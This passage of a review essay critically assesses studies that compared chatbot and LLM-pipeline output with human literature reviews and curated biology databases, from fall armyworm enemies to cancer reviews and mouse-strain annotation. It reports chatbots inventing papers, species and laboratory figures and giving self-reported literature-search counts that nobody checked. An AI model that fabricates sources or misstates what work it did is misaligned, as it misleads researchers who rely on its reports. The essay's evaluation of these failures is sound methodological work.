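| Pathogen prevalence, field | −84.5% to +2,400% | 6 times too low to 25 times too high |
| Mortality from pathogens, field | −99.2% to +51% | 125 times too low to 1.5 times too high |
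| Egg parasitism, laboratory | −50% to +1,200% | 2 times too low to 13 times too high |
| Larval parasitism, laboratory | −42.7% to +650% | 1.7 times too low to 7.5 times too high |
| Predation on eggs, laboratory | −19% to +8,439% | 1.2 times too low to 85 times too high |
| Predation on larvae, laboratory | −65.7% to +5,802% | 3 times too low to 59 times too high |

The largest errors by percentage are the overestimates for predators, while the largest by factor is a mortality figure about 125 times too low. Wyckhuys and colleagues conclude from the skewed deviations that the chatbots were too optimistic, but part of the skew comes from measuring errors in percentages, because an underestimate cannot exceed 100% and an overestimate can. The conclusion holds better for ScholarAI and DeepSeek, whose average deviations for the different groups and measures reached +1,435% and +734.5%, than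 for ChatGPT, whose averages ranged from −65.7% to +126.4%.

Some of the extreme percentages come from very small reference values. An estimate that is 2,400% too high is 25 times the reference value, and since prevalence can't exceed 100%, the reference value must be 4% or less. In the 2024 review by Wyckhuys and colleagues, only three average prevalences are that low: 0.6% for the fungus *Hirsutella*, 1.1% for *Entomophthora* and 3.0% for *Beauveria bassiana*. The figures for *Hirsutella* and *Entomophthora* each come from a single study. A chatbot estimate of 15% for *Hirsutella* would be 2,400% too high, but one study is weak evidence that the true figure is 0.6%.

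The review took its mortality figures only from trials in which researchers sprayed pathogens on the crop, and the average for every pathogen was above 60%. Because mortality cannot exceed 100%, a chatbot could overestimate it by at most about 62%, and the highest overestimate, 51%, was close to that limit. A chatbot that took "mortality" to mean deaths from natural infection would have given much lower figures, which may explain some of the underestimates. For predators, the 2024 review recorded prey eaten per day, per life stage or per lifetime, depending on the study. Mixing daily and lifetime counts could easily produce errors as large as 85-fold, although Wyckhuys and colleagues do not report checking for this.

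The lists of top species also differed. The researchers counted how many of the four sources (the three chatbots and the human review) named each species. The average count ranged from 1.1 for predators in the invaded regions to 1.9 for parasitoids in the Americas. Nearly every species counted appears in at least one source, so an average of 1 means almost no overlap, although the researchers describe the scale as running from 0 to 4. Four lists of 25 species with an average of 1.1 would contain about 91 different species. The researchers also left out species that only the human review named, which would each have scored 1 and lowered the averages.

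This measure does not separate agreement with the review from agreement among the chatbots. A species that all three chatbots name but the review lacks scores 3, the same as one named by the review and two chatbots. A top-25 list is also sensitive to small differences in the data, because a single extra paper can move a species on or off the list if its rate comes from only one or two studies. Although the prompts asked for the best performers, all three chatbots included species with peak parasitism rates of 1.1 to 5.0% or similarly low densities, and these rare species often displaced common ones. Wyckhuys and colleagues count their inclusion as a strength because it shows that the chatbots can find rare species.

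For pathogens and for the laboratory data, the researchers used a rank correlation to test whether the chatbots' figures put species in the same order as the review's, even if the figures themselves differed greatly. The correlation is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when there is no relationship. For parasitoids in the laboratory, no chatbot's figures correlated with the review's. For predators, the correlation was 0.90 for ChatGPT and 0.40 for DeepSeek, but judging by the reported p-values, ChatGPT's result covers only about nine species and DeepSeek's about 35. For pathogen prevalence, only ScholarAI's figures correlated with the review's, at 0.85 across about seven pathogens.

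For the other field data, Wyckhuys and colleagues used R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other set explains. For average parasitism, R² was 0.17 for ChatGPT and 0.31 for DeepSeek. For maximum parasitism, it was 0.34 for both. They write that the averages matched better than the maxima and suggest that the review's maxima may therefore contain errors, but R² was higher for the maxima with both chatbots.

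ScholarAI and DeepSeek agreed with each other much more than with the review. The correlations between the two chatbots were 0.91 for pathogen prevalence, 0.95 for pathogen mortality, 0.66 for parasitoids and 0.55 for predators. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because their errors do not appear to be independent. Both tended to overestimate, and both gave figures for the same apparently untested species.

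### Errors in named species

Wyckhuys and colleagues describe four kinds of error, one of which is the implausible result. ScholarAI and DeepSeek both gave laboratory rates of fall armyworm parasitism for the wasps *Meteorus laphygmae* and *Meteorus pulchricornis*, although the researchers knew of no such data for either species. Two chatbots reported that *Brachymeria ovata* and *Diapetimorpha introita* parasitise 42 to 55% of pupae in the laboratory. The researchers suspect that the figure for *Diapetimorpha introita* came from field observations.

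The *Meteorus pulchricornis* example is less clear-cut than it looks. For *Morphology and Ultrastructure of the Female Reproductive Apparatus of an Asexual Strain*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected this wasp and the fall armyworm from maize fields in eastern China in October 2020, then put armyworm larvae in tubes with female wasps and watched the wasps sting them. The paper gives no parasitism rate, so it doesn't support the chatbots' numbers. But it shows that researchers had tried the pairing in a laboratory, and an expert who marks an answer as invented can also overlook a relevant paper.

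ScholarAI also assigned some species to the wrong region. It placed the wasp *Microplitis manilae* and the predatory bug *Arma chinensis* among the top natural enemies in the Americas, and the fly *Archytas marmoratus* among those in the invaded regions. This matters because someone choosing an insect to protect or release needs to know whether it already lives in their region.

All three chatbots also routinely cited the wrong papers. For three predators, the earwig *Euborellia annulipes*, the lacewing *Mallada basalis* and the ladybird *Eriopis connexa*, they cited two reviews that cover only parasitoids. Wyckhuys and colleagues suggest that the data may be correct in some of these cases, but a reader still can't check the number by following the citation.

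Finally, ChatGPT sometimes returned a message that it could not reach enough information about predators, or gave data for only a few. This is probably the least harmful error, because the user can see the gap. These omissions may also have improved ChatGPT's accuracy score. If it gave figures mainly for well-studied predators, its values would be closer to the review's than those of a chatbot that filled in the whole table.

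The chatbots made few mistakes with species names. They sometimes listed the old and current names of one species as two species, as with *Chelonus texanus* and *Chelonus insularis*, but they rarely invented a species.

### How much the armyworm comparison can show

The researchers also checked the chatbots against a list from outside their own review. In 2023 the entomologist Marc Kenis published a paper listing 12 American parasitoids that scientists might introduce to the invaded regions. ChatGPT's list of the 25 best parasitoids in the Americas included ten of the 12, ScholarAI's eight and DeepSeek's seven. The top 20 in the human review included nine. On this check the chatbots did about as well as the experts, even though their lists agreed poorly with the experts' list. All three missed the fly *Lespesia archippivora*, which parasitises up to 55% of larvae in Central America.

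This result is encouraging, but the comparison slightly favours the chatbots, because their lists had room for five more names. The chatbots may also have read the paper that served as the check. It is one of the two they wrongly cited for predators, so it was probably among their search results. They could have copied some of the 12 names from it without comparing parasitism rates across studies.

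It is hard to know what the chatbots read because the only record came from the chatbots themselves. Wyckhuys and colleagues asked each one to describe its literature search as a PRISMA flow diagram, which shows how many records reviewers found, screened and kept. For parasitoids in the Americas, DeepSeek reported screening 387 papers, ChatGPT 260 and ScholarAI 132. The human team's search of a single index had returned 320 publications on parasitoids for the whole world. The researchers concluded from statistical tests on the chatbots' counts that all three had screened the literature comprehensively. But a language model can produce a flow diagram without having done the search, and the researchers did not check the counts by asking for lists of the papers and comparing them with an index.

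Differences between the prompts and the review also affect the scores. The prompts excluded experiments in which researchers had released natural enemies, but the review included some of these, for example with the egg parasitoids *Telenomus* and *Trichogramma*. Releasing these wasps raises the parasitism rate, so a chatbot that followed its instructions would seem to underestimate their parasitism rates, though this can't explain the overestimates. The human team also stopped adding papers in October 2023, nearly two years before the chatbots searched. Species that only the chatbots named in the invaded regions may therefore come from newer papers, or from surveys of maize insects made before the armyworm arrived. A newer human review, *Natural enemies of fall armyworm (Spodoptera frugiperda)* (2026), could help check some of them.

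Kris Wyckhuys led both the reference review and the test of the chatbots, and many of the same people worked on both. The team therefore knew enough to recognise errors such as the wrong region for *Microplitis manilae*. But when the review and a chatbot differed, no independent person judged which was right. The researchers acknowledge that their accuracy ranking holds only if the review reflects reality.

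Their conclusions are hard to reconcile. They call agreement on the top species "invariably low", but later report "high levels of human–machine agreement" on the strength of biological control. They report no separate test of broad patterns, such as which groups of enemies kill the most larvae, where agreement could be high even if the species lists differ. Their species-level correlations are mostly weak or absent. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the chatbots named many of the important parasitoids but gave unreliable numbers for them.

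### Nine pests and no human reference

In an earlier test, *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection* (Wyckhuys, 2025) compared two chatbots with each other instead of with a human review. DeepSeek-R1 could search the web, while Wyckhuys treated the free version of ChatGPT-4o as answering from memory. Both answered questions about three insect pests, three plant diseases and three weeds. For each insect pest, such as the silverleaf whitefly (*Bemisia tabaci*), Wyckhuys asked how well five kinds of non-chemical control (microbes, predators, parasitoids, plant extracts and farming practices) work in the laboratory, greenhouse and field. The prompts were long, with detailed rules for selecting studies. Wyckhuys had drafted them by asking DeepSeek how it would carry out such a review, which may have given DeepSeek an advantage.

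DeepSeek listed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many treatments as ChatGPT and reported drawing on 5 to 50 times as many publications, though these counts again came from the chatbots themselves. In one reply, DeepSeek reported 4,691 publications on farming practices against a single moth. ChatGPT's figures for whitefly control in China added up to 122% of its figures for the whole world, so they can't both be right. Reporting more publications didn't guarantee better coverage. ChatGPT named the fungus *Cordyceps javanica* as an enemy of the whitefly, based on a reported 18 publications on microbes, while DeepSeek reported 688 and left the fungus out.

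Wyckhuys found several fabricated findings. DeepSeek listed a nucleopolyhedrovirus (a type of insect virus) of the whitefly, with references, although no such virus is known. Both chatbots also reported that a silkworm parasite and a virus of another moth killed up to 85% or more of whiteflies, although neither has ever been reported to infect whiteflies. For cotton bollworm, ChatGPT reported that reduced tillage cut numbers by 75 to 80% in the laboratory, and DeepSeek reported 85 to 87% for hedgerows, also in the laboratory. Neither practice can be carried out in a laboratory, but the figures look no different from those for real experiments.

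Wyckhuys compared some of the chatbots' figures with published ones and concluded that both chatbots still got the general trends right. Several figures do agree. For example, the maximum whitefly control by microbes was 71%, within a published range of 60 to 75%. But the comparisons were selective, and some were between different measures. The chatbots' maximum figures for predators in the field averaged 73 to 85%, depending on the pest, and Wyckhuys compared these with a published average of 73%. Maximum figures should normally be well above an average.

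Without a human reference, the main evidence of quality was internal consistency, meaning how well a chatbot's figures fit together. A treatment that works well in the laboratory should tend to work well in the field, though usually less so. In DeepSeek's answers on the insect pests, laboratory averages predicted field averages with an R² of 0.838 across 187 treatments, compared with 0.219 across 73 treatments in ChatGPT's. Wyckhuys saw this closer fit as an advantage for DeepSeek.

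An R² of 0.838 is suspiciously high. In the later armyworm study, the same test gave 0.373 for the human review, 0.335 for ScholarAI and 0.261 for DeepSeek. The two studies' values are not directly comparable because they used different measures. The armyworm figures relate maximum parasitism in the field to average peak parasitism in the laboratory, for parasitoids alone. The nine-pest figures relate average reductions in pest numbers across five kinds of treatment and three insects, and pooling such different groups can raise R². But laboratory values still predicted field values strongly when Wyckhuys allowed for the pest and the kind of treatment, so pooling probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

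The size of the drop from laboratory to field is more revealing. For DeepSeek, Wyckhuys reports a paired t-test on the same 187 treatments, with a t value of 72. Dividing this by the square root of 187 gives 5.3, the ratio of the average drop to its standard deviation, so the standard deviation was only about a fifth of the average. If DeepSeek's field figures were 20 percentage points lower on average, nearly all of the individual drops would lie between about 12 and 28 points. For ChatGPT, the standard deviation was about as large as the average drop. In real trials, the drop should vary a lot from one treatment to another because it depends on the weather, the dose, the crop and how each team counts insects.

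Wyckhuys did not ask ChatGPT about diseases and weeds, but DeepSeek's answers on them show other signs of following a formula. DeepSeek ranked mixtures, turmeric extract and garlic extract as the three best plant-based treatments, in that order, for potato blight, wheat rust and Fusarium head blight. For plant-based weed control in China, it gave horseweed and amaranth identical averages and standard deviations, both in the laboratory (92.7 ± 3.3%) and in the field (78.3 ± 6.3%). Different experiments on different weeds would almost never produce such a match.

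A model could produce all of these patterns by writing a plausible laboratory figure and subtracting a fairly constant amount for the field. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek did so, and some of its figures clearly match published work. But high internal consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since invented numbers can be more regular than real ones. Low consistency is more useful as a warning, because a chatbot whose field results regularly exceeded its laboratory results would probably be wrong about one of them.

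For the roughly 40 treatments that both chatbots listed, DeepSeek's field averages had almost no relationship to ChatGPT's (R² = 0.026). At least one of the two must therefore have been wrong about most of the treatments, but the comparison can't show which.

### A cancer review in three tasks

In medicine, Sollini, Pini and colleagues, in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, compared chatbots with their own published review of actinium-225, a radioactive element that doctors attach to a molecule that targets prostate cancer cells. For that review, the team had found 4,362 references and included 18 studies. They split the work into three tasks (finding the studies, extracting the data and writing the paper) and gave each chatbot the correct human input for the later tasks. This made errors easier to locate, because a poor search could not spoil the extraction. They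 used simple prompts to see what results researchers without special training would get. They ran the test on 23 February 2025 and again on 25 April, after some of the companies had released new versions.

| Chatbot | Eligible studies found, out of 18 (February, April) | Invented studies (February, April) | Data entries fully correct (February, April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (o3-mini-high, then o4-mini-high) | 8, 9 | 10, 0 | 43%, 50% |
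| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | no access to PubMed | none | 92%, 82% |
| Gemini (2.0 Flash Thinking, then 2.5 Pro) | 0, 13 | 30, 0 | failed, 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5, 2 | 3, 0 | failed, 93% |
| Mistral Le Chat | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 89%, 79% |
| Grok 3 (April only) | 8 | 1 | excluded |

The best search, by Gemini in April, missed five of the 18 studies, a recall of 72%. With so few studies, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 88%. The results table lists all of Gemini's April results as real, eligible studies, although Sollini and colleagues mention one invented paper in their discussion. In February, Gemini had produced 30 invented papers and no eligible ones. The April search also used Gemini's Deep Research mode, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

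In February, ChatGPT's first lists of three or four papers contained no invented ones, but it began inventing papers when the researchers kept asking for longer lists. Gemini invented a few papers at first and many more after repeated requests. A prompt for exactly 25 parasitoids may have a similar effect, since it asks for a full list whether or not the chatbot has found enough evidence to fill it.

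The chatbots did much better when they were given the documents, as they are in pipelines. Sollini and colleagues uploaded the 18 articles and asked for a table of 198 entries. Four of the chatbots got at least 89% of the entries fully correct in at least one round, while ChatGPT scored 50% at best. Results also varied between rounds for reasons outside the researchers' control. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the same version name both times, yet its score fell by about ten points. The researchers treated their own published table as correct, so any mistakes in it would count against the chatbots.

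They had to exclude Grok from the extraction task because it found the published review on the web and reproduced its table. In the search task, any chatbot that could search the web in April might have found the same review and copied its list of studies. Gemini missed five studies, which suggests that it did not simply copy the list. Researchers can rule out copying only by hiding the published review from the search tools.

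Judging the quality of studies was harder. The team built a custom version of ChatGPT, gave it guidance documents and asked it to rate the risk of bias in the 18 studies. It agreed with the human rating on 56% of them, with a kappa of 0.29. None of the chatbots wrote a satisfactory full paper from the researchers' tables and figures. DeepSeek's draft was 487 words long, compared with 4,252 for the human paper, and only Claude's had a reference section. The chatbots were clearly faster, taking between 5 and 30 minutes to find and select studies, compared with about 50 hours for the researchers.

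### Expert ratings without a reference review

Experts can also rate answers directly, without comparing them with a published review. In *Battle of the Bots*, a test by the American weed-management project GROW, four weed scientists rated chatbots' answers to 24 typical farmers' questions from poor (0 points) to excellent (3). ChatGPT earned 60% of the possible points, and DeepSeek, Gemini and ExtensionBot, a smaller chatbot that draws on university advisory services, earned 51 to 56%. All four chatbots did badly on questions about herbicide labels, scoring 19 to 43%, perhaps partly because many outdated labels are still online. Only ExtensionBot consistently linked to its sources.

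Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, asked four deep-research tools for a review of their own field, oculomics, which uses signs in the eye to detect disease elsewhere in the body. Their prompt included a list of essential papers. Gemini's review lacked scientific depth and Perplexity's was too general. Manus, an agent built on Claude, cited nearly 300 papers, many of them missing from its reference list. OpenAI's Deep Research wrote the best review, so the researchers gave an unedited copy to experts and non-experts to judge.

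Non-experts struggled to tell the review from one written by a person. The experts also thought it mostly sound, and one judged that a mid-tier journal would probably accept it. But they found references to articles that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers, and real references with slightly altered titles. The text described prospective trials that never took place and wrongly stated that no AI device for oculomics had regulatory approval. Many claims had no citation, especially towards the end of the longer reviews. In places the tool had paraphrased earlier reviews instead of drawing on the original studies.

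Ong and colleagues give no scores or error counts, so their results can't be compared directly with those for actinium-225. Still, the experts caught errors that looked harmless to the non-experts. The tool invented fewer references when the prompt included a list of relevant papers, but its own reference list was then incomplete.

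## Model answers and extracted records compared with curated databases in ecology and biology

In the fall armyworm tests, researchers could rarely tell where a chatbot's wrong number came from. Curated databases allow more controlled tests because each fact in them has a known source. Researchers either ask models questions that a database already answers, or have models extract records from papers and then compare those with records people made.

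### An exam on conservation actions

Iyer, Christie and colleagues (2025), in *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval*, tested models with multiple-choice questions on Conservation Evidence, the Cambridge database of conservation actions. Of the 3,890 actions in the database, 2,250 had at least one study. The researchers reduced the page for each of these actions to its key messages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, wrote three or four questions per page. Software filters removed badly written questions, such as those with two versions of the correct answer or a correct answer that echoed the question. The researchers also dropped questions that asked only for an action's effectiveness category, leaving 1,867 questions with four options each.

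Ten models answered them under six conditions, which differed in what the model could read alongside the question.

| What the model could read | How often this included the right page | Correct answers, weakest to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 62.6–69.8% |
| Two pages from a keyword search | 61.8% of questions | 73.9–83.2% |
| Two pages from a search by meaning | 75.2% | 77.8–86.1% |
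| Two pages from a combined search | 83.2% | 80.1–90.2% |
| The right page and a random page on the same subject | Always | 86.1–94.4% |
| The right page alone | Always | 90.4–95.3% |

The keyword search ranks pages by how often they contain the words in the question, so it can miss a page about toads if the question mentions amphibians. The search by meaning uses a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The combined search takes the five best pages from each method, and another small model compares them with the question and picks two.

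The keyword search did worst, and a user would find its failures hard to notice. When it missed the right page, GPT-4o, the best model, still answered about 65% of the questions correctly, close to its score of 69.8% with nothing to read. (Iyer and colleagues do not report the 65% figure, but it follows from the table if GPT-4o did as well on the other questions as it did when given the right page and a random one.) Random guessing would give 25%, so the models clearly had some knowledge of conservation, perhaps from the database itself, which is free online. An answer based on this knowledge looks the same as one taken from the right page.

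Even when given only the right page, no model scored above 95.3%. Faulty questions probably explain much of the shortfall. Given the right page, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered all 45 questions in a smaller set that two researchers had checked by hand.

Six members of the Conservation Evidence team also answered these 45 questions, using the website. They averaged 94.8%, compared with 86.7 to 97.8% for the ten models with the combined search. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did significantly worse than the experts. The combined search found the right page for 88.9% of the questions, and the experts found it for 87.8%. The experts took a median of 140 seconds per question. They were a strong comparison group because they had built the database, but 45 questions are too few to show that models and experts are equally good. GPT-4o's 44 correct answers are compatible with a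 true accuracy from about 88% to nearly 100%.

### What multiple-choice questions leave out

A multiple-choice question shows the correct answer, so the model only has to recognise it. When the model answers an open question, it may leave out a harmful side effect, overstate a weak result or cite a study that does not exist, and the exam could not detect any of these errors.

The exam also covered only actions with evidence. For the other 1,640 actions, 42% of the list, the correct answer is that the database has no study, and the exam never tested whether a model would report this or invent an answer. Each question came from a single page, so no model had to compare results from several actions. The researchers also dropped the questions about effectiveness categories, which a site manager would probably ask first.

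Iyer and colleagues describe their scores as a plausible upper bound and recommend using such a system as a search tool that directs people to the right page. This is sensible because the user then reads text that experts have checked. Iyer and colleagues expect general chatbots without this kind of search to do badly at giving evidence-based advice.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested models on information from the Red List, the international database of species' extinction risk, whose assessors have to judge that risk from mixed evidence. The models were better at retrieving facts about species than at the ecological reasoning behind an assessment, and they did better on well-known vertebrates. The author considers them unsuitable for conservation assessments unless experts validate the results.

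### Pests and their natural enemies, from 200 abstracts to a global database

Models can also help to build a database. Scheepens, Millard and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models help facilitate the automated synthesis of information*, collected 58,791 abstracts on biological pest control and labelled 200 by hand, filling in 14 columns for each insect or other invertebrate, including its name, its role (such as predator or pest), the pests it controls and the place of the study. They used 100 of the labelled abstracts to improve their instructions to GPT-4 over three rounds and kept the other 100 for the final test. In the final prompt, they asked GPT-4 to list the species, fill in the table, and then review the table and correct any mistakes.

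| Field (final test) | Cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species found | 245 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Place of study | 149 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Role: parasitoid | 52 | 100% | 98.1% |
| Role: pest | 101 | 87.4% | 96.0% |
| Role: predator | 46 | 80.4% | 89.1% |
| Role: biological control agent, type not stated | 11 | 87.5% | 63.6% |
| Role: prey or host | 7 | 60.0% | 42.9% |
| Role: unclear | 15 | 40.0% | 13.3% |

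GPT-4 never confused predators, parasitoids and pests with one another, but its scores fell when the abstract did not state the role. It agreed with the researchers on only two of the 15 species whose role they had left as unclear. When an abstract described a species only as a natural enemy, GPT-4 often called it a predator. It may have been right in some of these cases, because the species were spiders or beetles, but a reader of the table can't tell which roles came from the abstract and which GPT-4 inferred.

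The researchers also made inferences, labelling organisms as pests because they were the targets of insecticide trials or of feeding trials with natural enemies. In the first 100 abstracts, GPT-4 missed 28 of these pests, none of which any abstract had explicitly called a pest. Some of the measured errors are therefore disagreements about how much to infer from an abstract, and clearer written rules for both the researchers and the model would probably remove many of them.

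The perfect precision for species in the final test may not hold for longer tables. In the first 100 abstracts, GPT-4 invented 43 species and left out 18 real ones, all in the two abstracts with the longest tables, of 25 and 58 rows. GPT-4 could write only about 1,500 words at a time, so the researchers had to ask it to continue longer tables. They suspect that it lost track of its own species list, which had been complete. No table in the final test had more than 12 rows, so the test could not show whether the problem remained. Averaging by abstract can also hide such errors. In the first set, precision was 93.6% across all rows but averaged 99.1% per abstract, because 98 of the 100 abstracts had no invented species.

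The final review step didn't help much. GPT-4 filled in some missing columns for one abstract, but it did not identify any of the missing or invented species. For 8 of the 244 species in the final test, it also linked the pest to farming or forestry without any basis in the text.

Scheepens, Freeman and Newbold presented the much larger successor to this study, *A global synthesis of herbivorous crop pests and their natural enemies*, on 1 October 2026. They used a language model to extract 179,001 interactions between species from the abstracts of 112,830 publications. The resulting database, DAPHNE, covers 17,219 animal species and records which species eat or parasitise which others, along with details such as the crops affected and whether a species is invasive. Most columns had precision and recall above 90% on a held-out test set.

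The conference abstract does not describe the prompt or give scores for individual columns, so it's unclear whether the roles that caused trouble in 2024 are now among the columns above 90%. Even a 5% error rate would put about 9,000 errors in a single column. If errors were independent, only about 60% of records with ten such columns would be entirely correct.

DAPHNE largely overlaps with other sources and also includes information they lack. Scheepens and colleagues see this as a strength. It probably mostly is, but some of the extra records will be extraction errors, and only checking a random sample against the abstracts would show how many.

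### Bees and pesticides, with experts involved throughout

Abstracts leave out most details of an experiment, such as the dose. In *MetaBeeAI*, Parkinson, Cerbone and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that reads full papers and has experts check its output. They tested it on studies of how neonicotinoids and related insecticides affect bees.

Reviewers first screened 4,509 search results with the help of ranking software, and 924 full papers went into the pipeline. Software split each paper into paragraphs and kept a link from each paragraph to its place in the original. GPT-4o then answered three questions about every paper:

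- Which bee species did the researchers test?
- Which pesticides did they test, at what doses, by what route and for how long?
- Did they also test other stressors, such as heat, parasites or poor diet?

For each question, the model picked out the relevant paragraphs, extracted answers from them and combined these into one answer. Experts could view the answer next to the paper, give it a star rating and write a corrected version. A second model compared the pipeline's answers with the corrected ones, identified the worst answers and suggested changes to the prompts, which the researchers made. Extraction from all 924 papers cost $444 (about 48 cents per paper) and took about 47 hours of computing.

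Thirteen experts rated answers from 180 papers. The answers on bee species averaged 7.0 stars, those on pesticides 6.2 and those on other stressors 5.6. However, when two experts rated the same answer, their ratings differed by 1.8 to 2.5 stars on average, more than the gap between the easiest and the hardest question.

The original prompts often failed when a paper mentioned something its researchers had not tested. In one case, the model listed two pesticides, thiamethoxam and imidacloprid, although the bees had received only imidacloprid. The model also sometimes reported additional stressors when a paper had none. Parkinson and colleagues rewrote the prompts with clearer instructions, examples and a fixed phrase for missing information, and the new answers scored significantly higher on four of the five measures.

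It is hard to say how much of this improvement is real. The second model compared texts, so it gave higher scores to answers that looked like the experts' notes. In one case, the old prompts produced a full sentence naming the honeybee subspecies *Apis mellifera carnica* and the new ones produced just the name, which is no more accurate. The researchers also seem to have scored the new prompts on the same papers they had used to find the old prompts' weaknesses. The experts wrote their corrections after seeing the model's answers, which may have influenced the corrections. Parkinson and colleagues say that their evaluation was mainly meant to find and fix errors and is not a definitive benchmark.

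### Vertebrate records from the Philippines

Conservation planners also need to know where researchers have recorded a species. *Human-in-the-loop large language models can accelerate biodiversity data mobilisation and synthesis* (2026) tested whether Codex, an OpenAI model, could extract such records from text on land vertebrates in the Philippines. Codex was more than 90% accurate and took less than a tenth of the time human reviewers needed. Its answers about species traits matched the human dataset in up to 100% of cases.

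Coordinates were harder to get right, especially when the researcher required an exact match. Accuracy improved when an error of 1 to 5 km was acceptable, though the abstract does not give the figures. Such an error makes little difference to a map of a whole island, but in steep country a point 5 km away can lie in a different kind of forest. Accuracy also varied between groups of animals and was very low for some, so the overall figure of 90% can't be assumed to hold for any particular group.

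### Mouse strains and cell lines in a genomics database

Molecular biologists have some of the largest hand-made datasets for testing models. Gemma, a database at the University of British Columbia, describes gene-expression experiments with terms from ontologies, which are fixed vocabularies with an identifier for each term. Trained student assistants choose the terms after reading each experiment's public record and any linked paper. Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, gave the same material to GPT-4o and compared its terms with those in Gemma.

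GPT-4o chose the right mouse strain from a list of 156 terms in 77% of 6,013 experiments. It chose the right cell line, a population of cells that laboratories grow indefinitely, in 59% of 3,377 experiments. The list of cell lines has 46,032 terms, too many for GPT-4o to process at once. So the model first named the cell line in its own words, a search by meaning found the 50 most similar terms, and the model chose one of these. This search could leave out the right term. In one experiment, GPT-4o correctly identified "BJ cells", but the search ranked the right term 87th, so the model wasn't given it and chose a different one.

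The strain score depends partly on how the researchers handled disagreements. GPT-4o's terms exactly matched Gemma's for 70% of the experiments. A curator then rechecked only the rest and accepted GPT-4o's answer in another 422, which raised the score to 77%. The FDA warns that rechecking only disagreements can inflate a score. But this recheck and a similar one for cell lines also found 247 experiments in which Gemma was wrong. In at least 37% of these, the experiment's own record or paper was inconsistent, for example giving the strain as FVB in one place and FVB/N in another.

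GPT-4o made many of the same mistakes as the curators. It missed the common strain C57BL/6 when the record spelled it "C57/Bl6". It also tended to choose a substrain, such as C57BL/6J, when the text supported only the parent strain. Adding one sentence to the prompt that asked for the most general strain consistent with the evidence significantly reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

On a sample of 500 experiments, Rogic and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4o and two newer models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. The inconsistent records and gaps in the reference probably limit all three. A curator checked 156 further cell-line terms proposed by the newer models and found that 45% were correct. These terms were not a random sample, but the result suggests that true accuracy on cell lines is higher than the scores.

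The researchers also asked each model to quote the text behind its choice. More than 98% of the quotes from all four models they checked appeared in the source, ignoring differences in punctuation and spacing. In one case, GPT-4o reported the substrain FVB/NJ but quoted a passage that said only FVB. A curator who reads the quote can spot such a mistake in seconds, so the quotes make a model with 77% accuracy much more useful than you would expect from its accuracy alone. They don't help with strains the model missed, because it gives no quotes for those.

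### How curators use models

Some databases already publish text written by models. According to Wood and colleagues, InterPro, a database of protein families, had more than 3,000 AI-generated descriptions by March 2024. RNAcentral, which covers RNA molecules that do not code for proteins, has more than 4,600 summaries written by GPT-4, which also checked them against their source sentences. About 85% passed on the first attempt and 97% after up to four rewrites. But GPT-4 was checking its own work, and the pest study shows that this kind of check may catch few errors.

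When AI extracts the facts themselves, curators mostly review its suggestions. GOFlowLLM is a pipeline that follows the curators' own flowcharts to record what microRNAs, a class of short RNA molecules, do. It processed 6,996 articles in under 57 hours and proposed 1,826 records. Curators checked a subset and agreed with the chosen term in 86.7% of cases, which measures precision but not recall. FuncFetch, which extracts data on enzymes, shows why recall matters too. Compared with a hand-made dataset, it identified the substances that enzymes act on with 86% precision but only 64% recall.

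Both sets of figures need a human baseline, which Rogic and colleagues did not measure for Gemma. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) measured one for papers on microbes that may cause cancer. Experts who answered the same questions about a paper fully or partly agreed with one another in 83.2% of 488 cases. Models' written answers were as similar to an individual expert's answer as two experts' answers were to each other. But the models' answers overlapped more with one another than the experts' did, so agreement among models is again weak evidence of accuracy.

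In January 2026, Wood and colleagues could find no published example of a model extracting detailed, standardised phenotypes (observable traits of organisms). *Frontier LLM-based agents can overcome the ontology curation bottleneck for natural phenotypes* (2026) reported one in May. It gave agents the same kind of workspace that a trained curator uses and had them record how anatomical traits differ between species. The agents' agreement with human curators was indistinguishable from the curators' agreement with one another. The measures of agreement gave partial credit for terms close in meaning to the right one, so the result doesn't show that agents and curators chose exactly the same terms.

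### Easy and hard fields

Names and places are the easiest fields to extract, because the text usually states them and each is a single item that software can look up in a list. They become harder when the required answer is more precise than the text, as with coordinates and mouse substrains, or when the text mentions several candidates. For 8 of 291 mouse experiments, giving GPT-4o the published paper as well as the public record led to an error, apparently because the paper also mentioned other strains.

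Models extract the direction of an interaction, such as which species eats which, more accurately when the text states it clearly. GPT-4 did well when an abstract called one species a predator and another a pest. It did badly on an abstract about native and invasive spiders that prey on each other, where it labelled one predator as prey and four as competitors. Wood and colleagues report good results for physical interactions between molecules, which have no direction, but found no published example of a model extracting causal relationships with appropriate evidence. In a database such as DAPHNE, a record with the two species reversed would present a pest as a form of pest control.

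Models also have trouble when information is absent. The bee pipeline reported stressors that nobody had tested, and GPT-4 assigned roles to species whose role was unclear. In one gene-expression experiment, GPT-4o mistook "NoCa", the researchers' label for patients with no cancer, for the name of a cell line. Instructions that tell the model exactly what to write when information is missing seem to help. Negated findings are a related risk. An abstract saying that a wasp did not attack a moth contains both names and the word "attack", so a model that missed the negation would record parasitism. Scheepens and colleagues did not score such cases separately in 2024, so their results don't show how often this happens.

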